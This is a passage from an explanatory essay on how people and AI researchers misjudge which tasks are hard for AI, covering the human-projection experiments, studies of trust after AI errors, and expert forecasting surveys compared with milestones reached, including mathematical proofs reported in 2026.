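They assume that people judge an AI as they would judge a student, with an ability-difficulty model. People must then estimate how difficult each task is for the AI. In the model, their estimate is

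$$\tilde{d}=\lambda\,d_{\text{human}}+(1-\lambda)\,d_{\text{AI}}$$

where the two difficulties on the right are the true ones for people and for AI, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Someone with λ = 0 knows how hard each task is for AI. Someone with λ = 1 simply uses how hard it is for people. Dreyfuss and Raux call this *human projection*, and they use the term for any case where people assume that what predicts human performance also predicts AI performance.

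The logistic formula for ability and difficulty shows why an AI's failure to count the r's in "strawberry" would matter so much to someone who assumes that tasks easy for people are also easy for AI. Suppose a solver is equally likely to be strong (ability 2) or weak (ability 0). An observer sees one result, on either an easy task (difficulty −2) or a hard one (difficulty 4), and then predicts how likely the solver is to succeed on a third task of difficulty 1.

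| Result seen | Chance the solver is strong | Predicted success on the third task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Passes the hard task | 87% | 67% |
| Passes the easy task | 53% | 51% |
| Fails the hard task | 47% | 49% |
| Fails the easy task | 13% | 33% |

Strong and weak solvers both usually pass the easy task and fail the hard one, so an observer learns almost nothing from those results. Surprising results, such as a failure on the easy task, are more informative. A weak solver fails the easy task 12% of the time and a strong one only 2%, so a failure is strong evidence that the solver is weak.

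This reasoning works well for people. But counting letters could have a difficulty of −2 for people and 4 for a language model, which receives text in chunks that are often several letters long. A miscount should then lower the chance that the model is strong from 50% to 47%. Someone who assumes the task is as easy for the model as it is for people would lower it to 13%. If the model passed an exam that is hard for people but easy for the model, the same person would raise the chance from 50% to 87%, when it should rise only to 53%.

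### Predicting ChatGPT's mathematics results

To see whether people reason this way, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems, from fourth grade to high school level, from an international school mathematics test. They measured each problem's human difficulty as the share of adults recruited online who got it wrong. In August 2023 they gave each problem once to ChatGPT 3.5, which solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for people. ChatGPT failed roughly a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty, so how hard people found a problem barely helped predict whether ChatGPT would solve it.

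That flat line describes one obsolete model on one kind of test, so the participants' beliefs are of more lasting interest than ChatGPT's scores. On a different test, the Dutch word puzzles in *The Shared Word* (2026), models generally did better on the items that more people got right.

Dreyfuss and Raux asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's results and 222 others to predict those of a randomly chosen person. Participants tried ten problems and estimated the percentage chance that ChatGPT or the person would solve each one, with small payments for accuracy. They were told nothing about difficulty, and those predicting ChatGPT were told nothing about human test-takers. Even so, the ChatGPT group's predictions fell from about 90% on the problems people found easiest to about 65% on the hardest. They overestimated ChatGPT on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

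Predictions for a person fell from 85% to 30%, about twice as steeply as those for ChatGPT. People may project human difficulty onto AI only in part. Or they may have thought of ChatGPT as an unusually able person, since an excellent student would find even the hardest school problems fairly easy. To check the second explanation, Dreyfuss and Raux looked at the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people's results. These participants' predictions for people fell about as gently as the predictions for ChatGPT, which suggests that much of the difference came from a higher opinion of ChatGPT's ability.

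### What a single result does to a belief

In the second part of the experiment, participants predicted the result on one very hard problem, saw how ChatGPT or the person had done on a different problem, and revised their prediction. As the model implies, they became more optimistic after a success on a hard problem than after a success on an easy one, and more pessimistic after a failure on an easy problem than after a failure on a hard one.

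After ChatGPT succeeded at a task, people's predictions of its performance rose by about 1.6 points more for each extra 10 percentage points of human difficulty. After it failed, their predictions fell by about 0.8 points less for each extra 10. The hard successes were about 80 points more difficult than the easy ones, so they would have raised predictions by about 13 points more. Hard failures would have lowered predictions by about 5 points less than easy ones.

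The effect of failures was smaller, but it is better evidence for the model. Participants were always predicting performance on a hard problem, so a hard success may have impressed them simply because the two problems were similar, even if they had no idea of general ability. Similarity should also have made a hard failure more discouraging than an easy one, but the easy failure was more discouraging.

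Dreyfuss and Raux don't insist that projection is a mistake. Most users know little about how an AI works, and human performance is a familiar place to start. A user who judged every task separately would avoid false inferences, but would need far more trials to find out where the AI is useful. Whether projection saves enough trials to justify its false inferences depends on how closely AI success follows human difficulty in the kind of work at hand.

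### Why projection can lead to all or nothing

Mistaken beliefs about AI can lead people to give it the wrong tasks. Suppose a manager's staff solve 78% of easy problems and 23% of hard ones, while an AI solves 66% of each. The best plan is to give the AI the hard problems and the staff the easy ones. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that a manager who fully projects human difficulty onto the AI, expecting it to do worse on problems people find harder, will never settle on this plan, however many results they see.

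The logistic formula can again model the manager's reasoning. If the staff have ability 0, their success rates imply a difficulty of −1.27 for the easy problems and 1.21 for the hard ones. Suppose the manager first gives the AI only the hard problems. It solves 66%, far more than the staff, and the manager infers an ability of 1.87. An agent with that ability should solve 96% of the easy problems, so the manager gives the AI those as well.

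Now the AI solves 66% of both the easy and the hard problems. No single ability level produces that pattern, but the best fit is about 0.9. An AI at that level should solve 90% of the easy problems and 42% of the hard ones. Both expected rates are higher than the staff's, so the manager keeps using the AI for everything, even though the staff do better on the easy problems.

A manager who tried the AI on the easy problems first would make the opposite mistake and underestimate it. The AI would do worse than the staff, so the manager would put its ability at −0.60, expect it to solve only 14% of the hard problems, and stop using it. The manager would then see no new results that could correct the estimate.

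In general, when one number stands for ability, an AI that seems better than people at one task must seem better at all of them. Using the AI for only some tasks is therefore never stable for someone who fully projects. Not using it at all is always stable, because people don't collect evidence against a pessimistic belief about a tool they don't use. Using it for everything is stable if its results are good enough overall. Dreyfuss and Raux also work out that, as an AI gradually improves, people who project adopt it too late and then give it too many tasks.

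The theory assumes that the manager never doubts their model of the AI. In the example, the manager keeps expecting the AI to solve 90% of the easy problems even though it keeps solving only 66%, a gap that real people might notice.

### Morgan and the black box

Dreyfuss and Raux put 117 people in the manager's position, using these same success rates. Over 60 rounds, participants chose whether a person or an AI should attempt a problem and then saw whether their choice succeeded. Colored borders marked the problems as grade-school or high-school level. At the end, they decided who would attempt ten more problems of each kind.

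Fifty-nine participants saw an AI called "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and whose sample answers appeared as if someone were typing. The other 58 saw the same AI under the name "black box", with a description that avoided any reference to humans. The researchers expected the human-like version to encourage projection. In the Morgan group, 34% of participants ended up giving the AI both kinds of problem, compared with 15% in the black-box group. The share who made the best choice was 55% with Morgan and 73% with the black box.

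The first of these results is better supported. In an earlier sample of 309 people, presenting the AI as a black box also led fewer participants to give it everything, but it did not lead more of them to make the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux concluded that many participants had misjudged which problems were harder for people, so they added the school levels and ran the experiment again. The evidence that the black-box presentation improves decisions therefore comes from one small sample and a design they changed after seeing the first results.

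The black box also lowered people's expectations of the AI in general, which alone could have made them use it less. But the difference in full adoption remained about as large when the researchers adjusted for participants' initial expectations.

The experiment also shows the limits of the all-or-nothing theorem. Even with Morgan, more than half of the participants settled on the mixed plan, which nobody who fully projects would keep. Sixty rounds of clear feedback on two labeled kinds of problem were enough for most people to notice that the AI was better at one and worse at the other, but everyday users rarely get such clear feedback.

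The way a model is presented can affect more than beliefs about its accuracy. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) asked people about 40 mental capacities in language models, and their answers depended on how a message had portrayed the models. People also project human preferences onto AI. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose when acting for a human user. Their average predictions were substantially closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

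### Bad answers from a parenting chatbot

Dreyfuss and Raux ran an experiment outside the laboratory using Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to a library of answers that people have checked, and doesn't write its own advice. Its typical mistake is to give a sound answer to a different question.

The researchers looked for pairs of real conversations in which two users asked Dewey the same thing in different words and Dewey misunderstood both. Parents rated the two answers equally useless but thought one misunderstanding was more reasonable. For example, when two users asked which car seat to buy, Dewey told one where in the car to put the seat and gave the other advice about brands of baby food.

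The 905 participants, all parents or expectant parents, read three useful answers followed by two useless ones, which were reasonable misunderstandings for the first group and unreasonable ones for the second. Participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell in both groups, but the fall was 80% larger in the second group, and the fall in trust was 75% larger. When the researchers offered a link to either Dewey or a collection of parenting articles, 49% of the first group and 39% of the second chose Dewey.

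The researchers also recorded who used Dewey in the following three weeks. The shares were 3.3% and 1.3%, or about 15 and 6 people, so this part of the result could easily have come out differently.

Every answer came from the same chatbot, Dewey, so its overall accuracy was the same whichever mistakes a participant saw. If a person answered a question about car seats with advice on baby food, they would seem confused or inattentive, and it would be sensible to stop asking them. But Dewey made this mistake because it measured similarity between texts differently from a human reader, and most of its answers were very useful.

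If people judge AI mistakes by how human they look, some current errors may damage trust less than the "strawberry" error did. On Humanity's First Exam, the Google benchmark of questions that are easy for people, Kelly and colleagues found that about 40% of models' failures were near misses, with a count off by one or a single element wrong. A person might well miscount by one. But the questions are very easy, and Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematics experiment suggests that failures on easy questions lower expectations most.

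### An experiment where easy mistakes cost no more

In a more recent experiment, people's spending did not follow the pattern. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. One, three or five of the attempts failed, on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others.

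Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, each worth 50 cents if the tool succeeded. A randomly drawn price determined whether they got to use it and what they paid, so it made sense to bid what they thought the chance was worth. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. It was 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones. The researchers had predicted a clear difference between simple and complex diagrams, but this one was small enough to be chance.

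Failures on simple diagrams lowered participants' stated expectations of how useful AI would be to them more than failures on complex ones did, so people may project human difficulty onto AI more in what they say than in what they pay. Anthis and colleagues also suggest that a tool with un-human-like weaknesses is acceptable when the weaknesses are easy to learn. For example, a calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at conversation, but people find it easy to use. Their participants saw the diagrams in increasing or decreasing order of complexity, so the pattern of failures was fairly easy to see.

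The average bid may also hide some learning. Someone who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams should have bid less on the new simple diagrams and more on the complex ones. These changes could cancel out, leaving that person's average bid the same as if they had noticed nothing.

An unplanned follow-up analysis by Anthis and colleagues found that one group did react to easy failures. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five failures on simple diagrams bid less than those who saw five on complex ones. People who followed AI more closely showed no such difference, perhaps because they had already learned that AI fails at easy things. If so, projection may be weaker now than in 2023, when Dreyfuss and Raux ran their mathematics experiment, but one unplanned comparison is weak evidence for that.

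### Which questions people connect

All of those experiments stayed within one kind of task. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) tested how people reason across subjects, using 16,347 questions from 79 benchmark tasks that ranged from law and literature to logic puzzles. Participants estimated the chance that a language model would answer one question correctly. They then saw its answer to another question and could change their estimate. The paper uses the term *human generalization function* for the rule by which people revise their beliefs after seeing such an answer.

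For most random pairs of questions, participants didn't change their estimate. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for instance, gives people little reason to think a model can do arithmetic. In forecasting terms, people have no linking assumption for most pairs of tasks. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people think in terms of several abilities, so they treat success in mathematics as evidence about physics but not about literature.

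Random pairs of questions would rarely have changed people's minds, so Vafa and colleagues trained a program to find pairs that were more likely to do so and used it to choose most of the later questions. The resulting 18,972 judgments therefore overstate how often people generalize from one answer to another.

Whether people would change their estimate was fairly predictable. BERT, a small language model from 2018, learned to predict this from the text of two questions and whether the first answer was right. Given one pair of questions that changed people's estimates and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly 81% of the time. A program given only whether the first answer was right did so 60% of the time.

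BERT's predictions for random pairs also resemble the pattern in the mathematics experiment. Its predicted chance that people would change their view of a model was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one example, a model's correct answer to a simple question about colors would probably not affect people's opinion of its ability in chemistry, but a wrong answer might well lower it.

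### How a better model can do worse

A benchmark tests every model on the same questions. In ordinary use, people choose which questions to ask based on what they think the model can do. Vafa and colleagues point out that one model can therefore be better than another on every question and still give worse results in use.

In their example, two models answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, a combination nobody would expect in a student. Suppose a user has 100 questions on each of these three topics. The user correctly sees that the first model can only do arithmetic and gives it only the arithmetic questions, all of which it gets right. After seeing the second model do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, the user assumes it can do all mathematics and gives it all 300 questions.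 It gets 200 right, so its accuracy in use is 67%, compared with 100% for the weaker model.

The second, stronger model gives the user 100 more right answers and 100 more wrong ones. The user is worse off with it only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good. If a wrong answer does less harm than that, the stronger model is still the better choice, even though the user misjudged it.

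Vafa and colleagues prove that if one model gets right every question that another does, and neither is perfect or useless, some way of choosing questions would produce this kind of reversal. To see how people's actual beliefs fit real models, they used BERT to estimate what people would believe about eight models after seeing one answer, and compared those beliefs with the models' answers on 500 sampled pairs of questions.

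On their measure, a model scores higher when people are confident in it where it is right and doubt it where it is wrong. The weights depend on how cautious the user is. Someone who considers a wrong answer as bad as a right one is good should use a model whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models for that user, 0.569. Someone who considers a wrong answer 99 times as bad as a right one is good should use a model only when that chance is above 99%. GPT-4 came last for that user, with 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, came first with 0.392.

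Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, but the reversal is much weaker evidence for this than the ranking suggests. At the 99% threshold, wrong answers carry so much weight that a model's score is close to people's average doubt about the questions it gets wrong. The scores therefore imply that people were almost equally confident in the two models on those questions, at about 62% for GPT-4 and 61% for Alpaca.

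The score also adjusts for the number of mistakes, so it doesn't reward GPT-4 for making fewer of them. A cautious user could still have received fewer wrong answers from GPT-4 than from Alpaca. But at this threshold, the estimated confidence in wrong answers was above 60% for every model, large or small, so people had little idea which questions a model would get wrong.

Llama-2 70B, an open model from 2023, worked out a quantity in economics but got a basic arithmetic problem wrong. It also tracked one player's position through a series of swaps in a soccer match, then failed a nearly identical question about another player. In both cases, participants who had seen the right answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right. The model is now outdated, but the second case shows how surface resemblance between tasks can mislead people about what an AI can do.

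### One impression of the whole system

Most single answers from an AI don't affect people's beliefs about how it will do on unrelated questions, but longer experience with an assistant can. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used one simulated AI assistant for three tasks. Its accuracy was fixed at 30% for checking grammar, 60% for planning travel and 90% for answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten rounds, and after every round participants saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

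People carried their impressions of the AI from one task into the next. Those whose final estimate of its accuracy on one task was 10 points higher began the next with an estimate about 3 points higher, or about 4 in a simpler analysis. Some of this might be because some people were more optimistic on every task. But the researchers varied the order of the tasks, and the AI's actual accuracy on one task also predicted people's first estimate for the next when the analysis left out their earlier estimates.

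A user who has just watched an assistant fail at grammar has learned something about who built it and how well. If AI abilities tend to go together, the user can reasonably start with a lower estimate of its travel planning. Biswas and colleagues are too strict in treating any carry-over between unrelated tasks as irrational. Such carry-over misled people in this experiment because the researchers had set the accuracy of each task separately.

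Within each task, participants' estimates moved toward the AI's true accuracy, but only about half as fast as Bayes' rule required. The researchers based this standard on what participants had said, before they began, about how far one right or wrong answer from the AI would change their estimate. Because people updated so slowly, a mistaken first impression from another task could last for some time.

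National surveys suggest that many people have a broadly favorable impression of AI. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) asked how much people trusted language models to give accurate information on public services, elections, climate change, health and legal matters. On each topic, between 63% and 70% trusted them at least somewhat. This narrow range is consistent with people having a single impression of the whole system, but all five topics involve looking up information, and the models may be about equally reliable on them.

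Trusting the information an AI gives is different from believing it can do a task. Someone can trust an AI's account of tenancy law and still doubt that it could argue a case. A survey of what the public thinks AI can do would need to name specific tasks, ask how likely AI is to succeed at each, and check the answers against real results.

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans argues that the benefit people get from an uneven AI depends both on how good it is on average and on whether they can find out where it is reliable. If so, even an accurate overall impression has limited value. Suppose an assistant is right 60% of the time on average, but less often on grammar and more often on pictures. A user who knows only the average would overuse it for grammar and underuse it for pictures.

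### Carlini's prediction game

*A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023), an online game, was an early attempt to test people's beliefs about whether AI could do specific tasks. Players read 28 questions and gave the probability that GPT-4, as first released, would answer each correctly. Carlini, a computer scientist, suspected that most people who spoke confidently about the limits of language models didn't know what existing models could do. Carlini has since added a warning that current models probably behave very differently.

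The game scores predictions by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a player gave to what actually happened. Lower scores are better. A player who gives GPT-4 a 90% chance of success scores 0.11 if it succeeds and 2.30 if it fails, and one who says 99.9% and is wrong scores 6.91. Saying 50% scores 0.69 either way, so a player can always get that score without knowing anything about GPT-4.

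In a saved results page from Carlini's game, the average loss of other players was above 0.69 on 26 of the 28 questions. Leaving the answer at 50% gives a loss of about 0.69, so the players as a group would have scored better on those 26 questions by doing that. The two exceptions were a question about the capital of France, with an average loss of 0.12, and a calculus problem, at 0.56. On a question about the best move in tic-tac-toe, the average was 2.22.

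Overconfidence alone can produce scores like these, even in players who are right much more often than chance. A player who correctly predicts success or failure on 70% of the questions but is 99% sure every time would have an average loss of 1.39, twice the loss from always saying 50%. With the same predictions and a confidence of 70%, the average loss would be 0.61.

A minority of players can also raise the average a lot. If a fifth of them gave a probability of 0.1% to what happened, they alone would add 1.38 to the average. The averages also don't show whether players expected too much or too little of GPT-4.

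The players chose to take part, so they were probably more interested in AI than most people and perhaps more sure of their opinions. The questions weren't a random sample of tasks either. Carlini invited players to submit new ones that revealed "surprising capabilities or weaknesses in GPT-4". If Carlini chose the original 28 by the same standard, players would have done worse on them than on the questions people ordinarily ask.

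## Did AI researchers foresee which tasks AI would master first?

AI researchers should know better than the public which tasks are hard for AI. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023, asking when AI would be able to do tasks as different as folding laundry and proving new theorems. Because the surveys covered so many tasks, we can check whether the researchers correctly predicted the order in which AI would master them, as well as the timing.

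### How the surveys worked

AI Impacts invited people who had recently published at leading machine learning conferences, and 352 took part in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The 2023 participants were 15% of those with a working email address, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The first two surveys covered 32 tasks and the third covered 39. In 2023 each person answered questions about four tasks, so each task received about 250 answers.

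The question was when a task would become "feasible". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines this as the point when one of the best-resourced labs could do the task within a year if it chose to. A task could therefore be feasible before anyone had done it.

Half the respondents gave the years by which they thought the chance that a task would be feasible would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that the task would be feasible within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50% as the group's forecast.

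A date produced this way can hide a lot of disagreement. Suppose half the respondents are nearly sure that a task will be feasible within ten years, and the other half are nearly sure it will take more than fifty. The average probability rises to about 50% in ten years and stays there for the next forty, so a few different answers could move the group's date by decades.

A separate 2019 survey reused 18 of the 2016 tasks. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) analysed answers from 296 researchers, with an average of 36.5 forecasts per task. They asked when AI would have publicly achieved each task, because that is easier to check than whether some lab could have done it.

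### What researchers expected to take longest

In 2023 researchers gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. They expected the other six to take longer:

- working out the equations that govern a virtual world (12 years)
- replicating a good machine learning paper (12 years)
- installing the electrical wiring in a new home (17 years)
- researching and writing a good machine learning paper (19 years)
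- proving theorems that top mathematics journals would publish (22 years)
- solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem (27 years)

The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous math questions, each carrying a $1 million prize since 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one by the time of the survey. The researchers forecast that AI would solve such a problem in 2050, but it took about three years.

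### Two Millennium problems in three months

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the Millennium problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, which presents an internal AI system's proof that it can. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest. A vortex spirals inward, spinning faster as its core shrinks, until the equations break down at a point.

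The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI had set the system to work on all six open Millennium problems a week earlier. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any." Up to 10,000 copies of the AI worked at once, and they found the Navier-Stokes proof in about 88 hours. Writing and checking the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step, took another 17 hours.

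The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he found while working with the company's Claude model. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checkers. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, had given a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

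In the survey's wording, AI would be given a list of long-standing unsolved problems and solve one "without more input from humans". The Navier-Stokes result fits this closely, since OpenAI gave its system a list and the system solved one. But people had already made progress on that problem. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had spent almost a year on closely related problems. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it began after hearing rumors that two Millennium problems had been resolved.

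According to The Pioneer, OpenAI said that its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before its public release, but that it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. A commenter on *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, argued that people had already done the most difficult part of the research, which is finding the path to explore.

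That makes the achievement less surprising, but it doesn't change whether the task was feasible. The survey ruled out further human help once the AI had its list, but it didn't rule out using earlier mathematics, which human mathematicians rely on too. The Riemann proof fits the wording less well because Alpöge worked on it with Claude.

The milestone on publishable theorems is harder to judge. It required AI to come up with the theorems itself and prove them "routinely and autonomously". In October 2026 OpenAI released 706 significant results at once, which Williams says mathematicians call "The Drop". That seems routine enough, but it is less clear that AI chose what to prove.

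### Forecasts and dates

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander dated the milestones that AI had reached by 2023 and compared them with the forecasts. The 2016 and 2022 columns below use his figures, which are the medians of the years by which respondents gave AI an even chance of reaching each milestone. The 2023 column uses the averaged curves and includes only the tasks forecast to take longest.

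| Task | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | 2023 forecast | Reached | Source for date reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | – | 2019 | Alexander |
| Group unfamiliar objects into classes | 2020–21 | 2025 | – | 2021 | Alexander |
| Write simple Python code | 2026 | 2025 | – | 2021 | Alexander |
| Turn a video into one from a new angle | 2026 | 2027 | – | 2021 | Alexander |
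| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2027 | – | 2022 | Alexander |
| Explain an AI's moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | – | 2022 | Alexander |
| Write a good high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | – | 2023 | Alexander |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2026 | 2027 | – | 2020, or not by 2023 | Zhang and colleagues; Alexander |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | – | Not by 2023 | Alexander |
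| Fold laundry as well as shop staff | 2021–22 | 2027 | – | Not by 2023 | Alexander |
| Prove publishable theorems | 2066 | 2037 | 2045 | October 2026, arguably | Williams |
| Wire a new home | – | – | 2040 | No known case | – |
| Solve a long-standing mathematics problem | – | – | 2050 | September 2026 | OpenAI |

In the 2025 journal version of the survey paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared the 2022 and 2023 forecasts for theorems using the same method and found almost no change. The forecast seems to move eight years later between those years because the answers were combined in two different ways.

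### Good marks for 2016, bad marks for 2022

Early scorings of the 2016 survey were favorable. Alexander found that researchers had dated six milestones too early and six too late, so they were neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic overall. They had predicted the correct year for the history essay. Their only outright miss was Angry Birds, a game about knocking down towers with a catapult, which they had been 90% sure AI would master by then.

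A web forum post from early 2023 gave the researchers' 2016 forecasts a Brier score of 0.21. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Zhang and colleagues instead counted how many milestones AI had reached by the start of 2022. The 2016 forecasts implied about four, and AI reached two, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

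The 2022 survey did much worse. By Alexander's dates, every milestone AI had reached by 2023 came sooner than the 2022 respondents expected, and in most cases they had given less than a 10% chance of it happening so soon. AI had reached some of them before the survey. For example, an AI beat top poker players in 2019, but respondents forecast 2027. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey closed, met five milestones that respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

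Alexander suspects that, whatever year they were asked, respondents predicted about three years for tasks that sounded easy, five to ten for medium ones and fifty for hard ones. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later, half the six-year shift that unchanged waiting times would have produced. If he is right, the 2016 researchers did well partly because their usual waiting times happened to match the pace of AI progress in the following years.

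### Wrong order or only the wrong pace?

If the researchers got the order right but underestimated how quickly the whole field was moving, they had a sound idea of which tasks are harder for AI. Choosing a bad comparison task would not explain that error. Getting the order wrong would mean that something misled them about which tasks are harder.

The researchers' forecasts were further off for some tasks than for others. They expected a Millennium problem to take 27 years, and it took about three. If every task had become feasible nine times sooner than forecast, wiring a house would have been feasible within two years, by autumn 2025. All 33 tasks with forecasts of ten years or less would have been feasible by about the end of 2024, including folding laundry as fast as a shop employee and building any LEGO set. Robots fell far short of this. Late in 2026 they were still bad at loading a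 dishwasher, and nothing they did came close to wiring a house.

Researchers were wrong about the order in which AI would master advanced mathematics and manual work. They expected AI to wire a house ten years before it solved a Millennium problem. They also expected it to fold laundry before it won the Putnam, a hard mathematics contest for university students.

The evidence is more mixed across all the milestones. For the 2022 survey, Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the tasks researchers expected AI to master soonest and those it did master.

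A simple count from Alexander's table makes the researchers look slightly better. By 2023, AI had reached 11 of the 32 milestones. Pairing each of these with each of the other 21 gives 231 pairs, and a forecast in the right order would put the reached milestone first in every pair. Counting ties as half, the 2016 researchers got 62% of the pairs right and the 2022 researchers got 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. With so few milestones, either result could be luck.

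Much of this count is ties, because researchers gave so many tasks the same date. In 2016 their median forecast was 2026 for 15 of the 32 tasks, and in 2022 it was 2027 for 16 of them. So they hardly expressed any view about the order of about half the tasks.

The forum scoring showed more information in the 2016 order. When its writer randomly swapped the forecast dates among the tasks, the Brier score worsened from 0.21 to 0.31. Making every wait 1.5 times as long worsened it only to 0.26, and shortening every wait correspondingly worsened it to 0.29. But the writer shuffled the dates only once, and the scoring stopped in early 2023, when the researchers' very late dates for theorems and the Putnam still looked sensible.

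### Did human difficulty mislead them?

The mistakes about mathematics and housework are consistent with researchers judging how hard a task is for AI by how hard it is for people, since almost anyone can fold a shirt but very few can prove a publishable theorem. According to Grace and colleagues, researchers expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems.

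Their answers about jobs fit the same explanation. When asked in 2023 to name an occupation that would be among the last to become fully automatable, researchers most often chose one in computing or mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77). Asked when four specific jobs would become automatable, they put retail salesperson first, followed by truck driver, surgeon and AI researcher. That order roughly matches how long people train for each job. But researchers know the difficulties of their own work best, which could also have led them to expect it to be automated last.

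But researchers can't have judged tasks only by how hard they are for people. They expected AI to take longer to wire a house than to win the Putnam, though many more people could learn to do the wiring. In 2023 they evidently knew that some physical work was hard for machines. They were mainly wrong about how long AI would take to master research mathematics.

Researchers may also have extrapolated from recent successes. The 2016 survey ran in May and June, within months of AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol. They expected AI to beat the best players at Angry Birds and the strategy game StarCraft by 2020, and to outplay novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes' practice by 2021. According to the forum scoring, AI advanced more slowly than forecast in games and robotics, and faster in writing and coding. If AlphaGo shaped these answers, researchers chose a poor comparison task because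 it was prominent, not because it was hard for people.

We can't tell from the dates alone how much each explanation contributed. The difficulty of proving theorems for humans better explains the error about theorems, because AI had no recent failure in mathematics that could have made researchers pessimistic, as AlphaGo's success could have made them optimistic about games. AI's recent success in games better explains the error about Angry Birds, which was among the three tasks researchers expected soonest in 2023, after they had already been wrong about it twice.

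### Could the surveys themselves be at fault?

The order in which AI reaches milestones depends partly on where labs spend money. OpenAI used millions of dollars' worth of computing on Navier-Stokes, and few people would spend that on Angry Birds. In the surveys, "feasible" meant that a leading lab could do the task if it tried, so Angry Birds may have been feasible for years without anyone proving it. That makes Angry Birds, one of the surveys' most quoted failures, weaker evidence that the forecasts were wrong. Low spending is a poor explanation for the errors in forecasts about manual work, because a robot that could wire houses would be worth a fortune.

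Judges also disagree about which milestones AI has reached. Zhang and colleagues count the Atari task as done in March 2020, when DeepMind published its Agent57 system, but Alexander still listed it as unreached in 2023. The forum scorer counted ten milestones as reached by February 2023 but thought the true number could be from 7 to 15. This uncertainty could change the pair count above, but there is no similar doubt about whether a computer-checked proof of a Millennium problem came before a robot electrician.

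Sample size matters more for the smaller surveys. Zhang and colleagues found that 13 of 18 forecasts had moved earlier between 2016 and 2019, while Grace and colleagues found that 15 of 18 were later in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016. Samples of a few dozen people, together with different wording and methods of averaging, could produce such a reversal even if opinions had not changed. The 2016 researchers expected AI to write a bestselling novel in 2046 by one method of averaging and in 2059 by another. But the 2023 survey had about 250 answers per task, so sampling error is very unlikely to explain a forecast of 27 years for something that took three.

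Changing the wording of a question had a surprisingly large effect on the forecasts. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined answer gave an even chance by 2047. It asked others the same question about every occupation, and the date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The forecasts also implied that machines would beat people at every task before they could fully replace surgeons.

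Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the question about occupations followed questions on particular jobs. Some people may also have thought of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks.

The format of the answer also affected the forecasts. Respondents who named a year for each probability gave machines an even chance of beating people at every task within 17 years, while the answers of those who gave a probability for each year implied 34 years.

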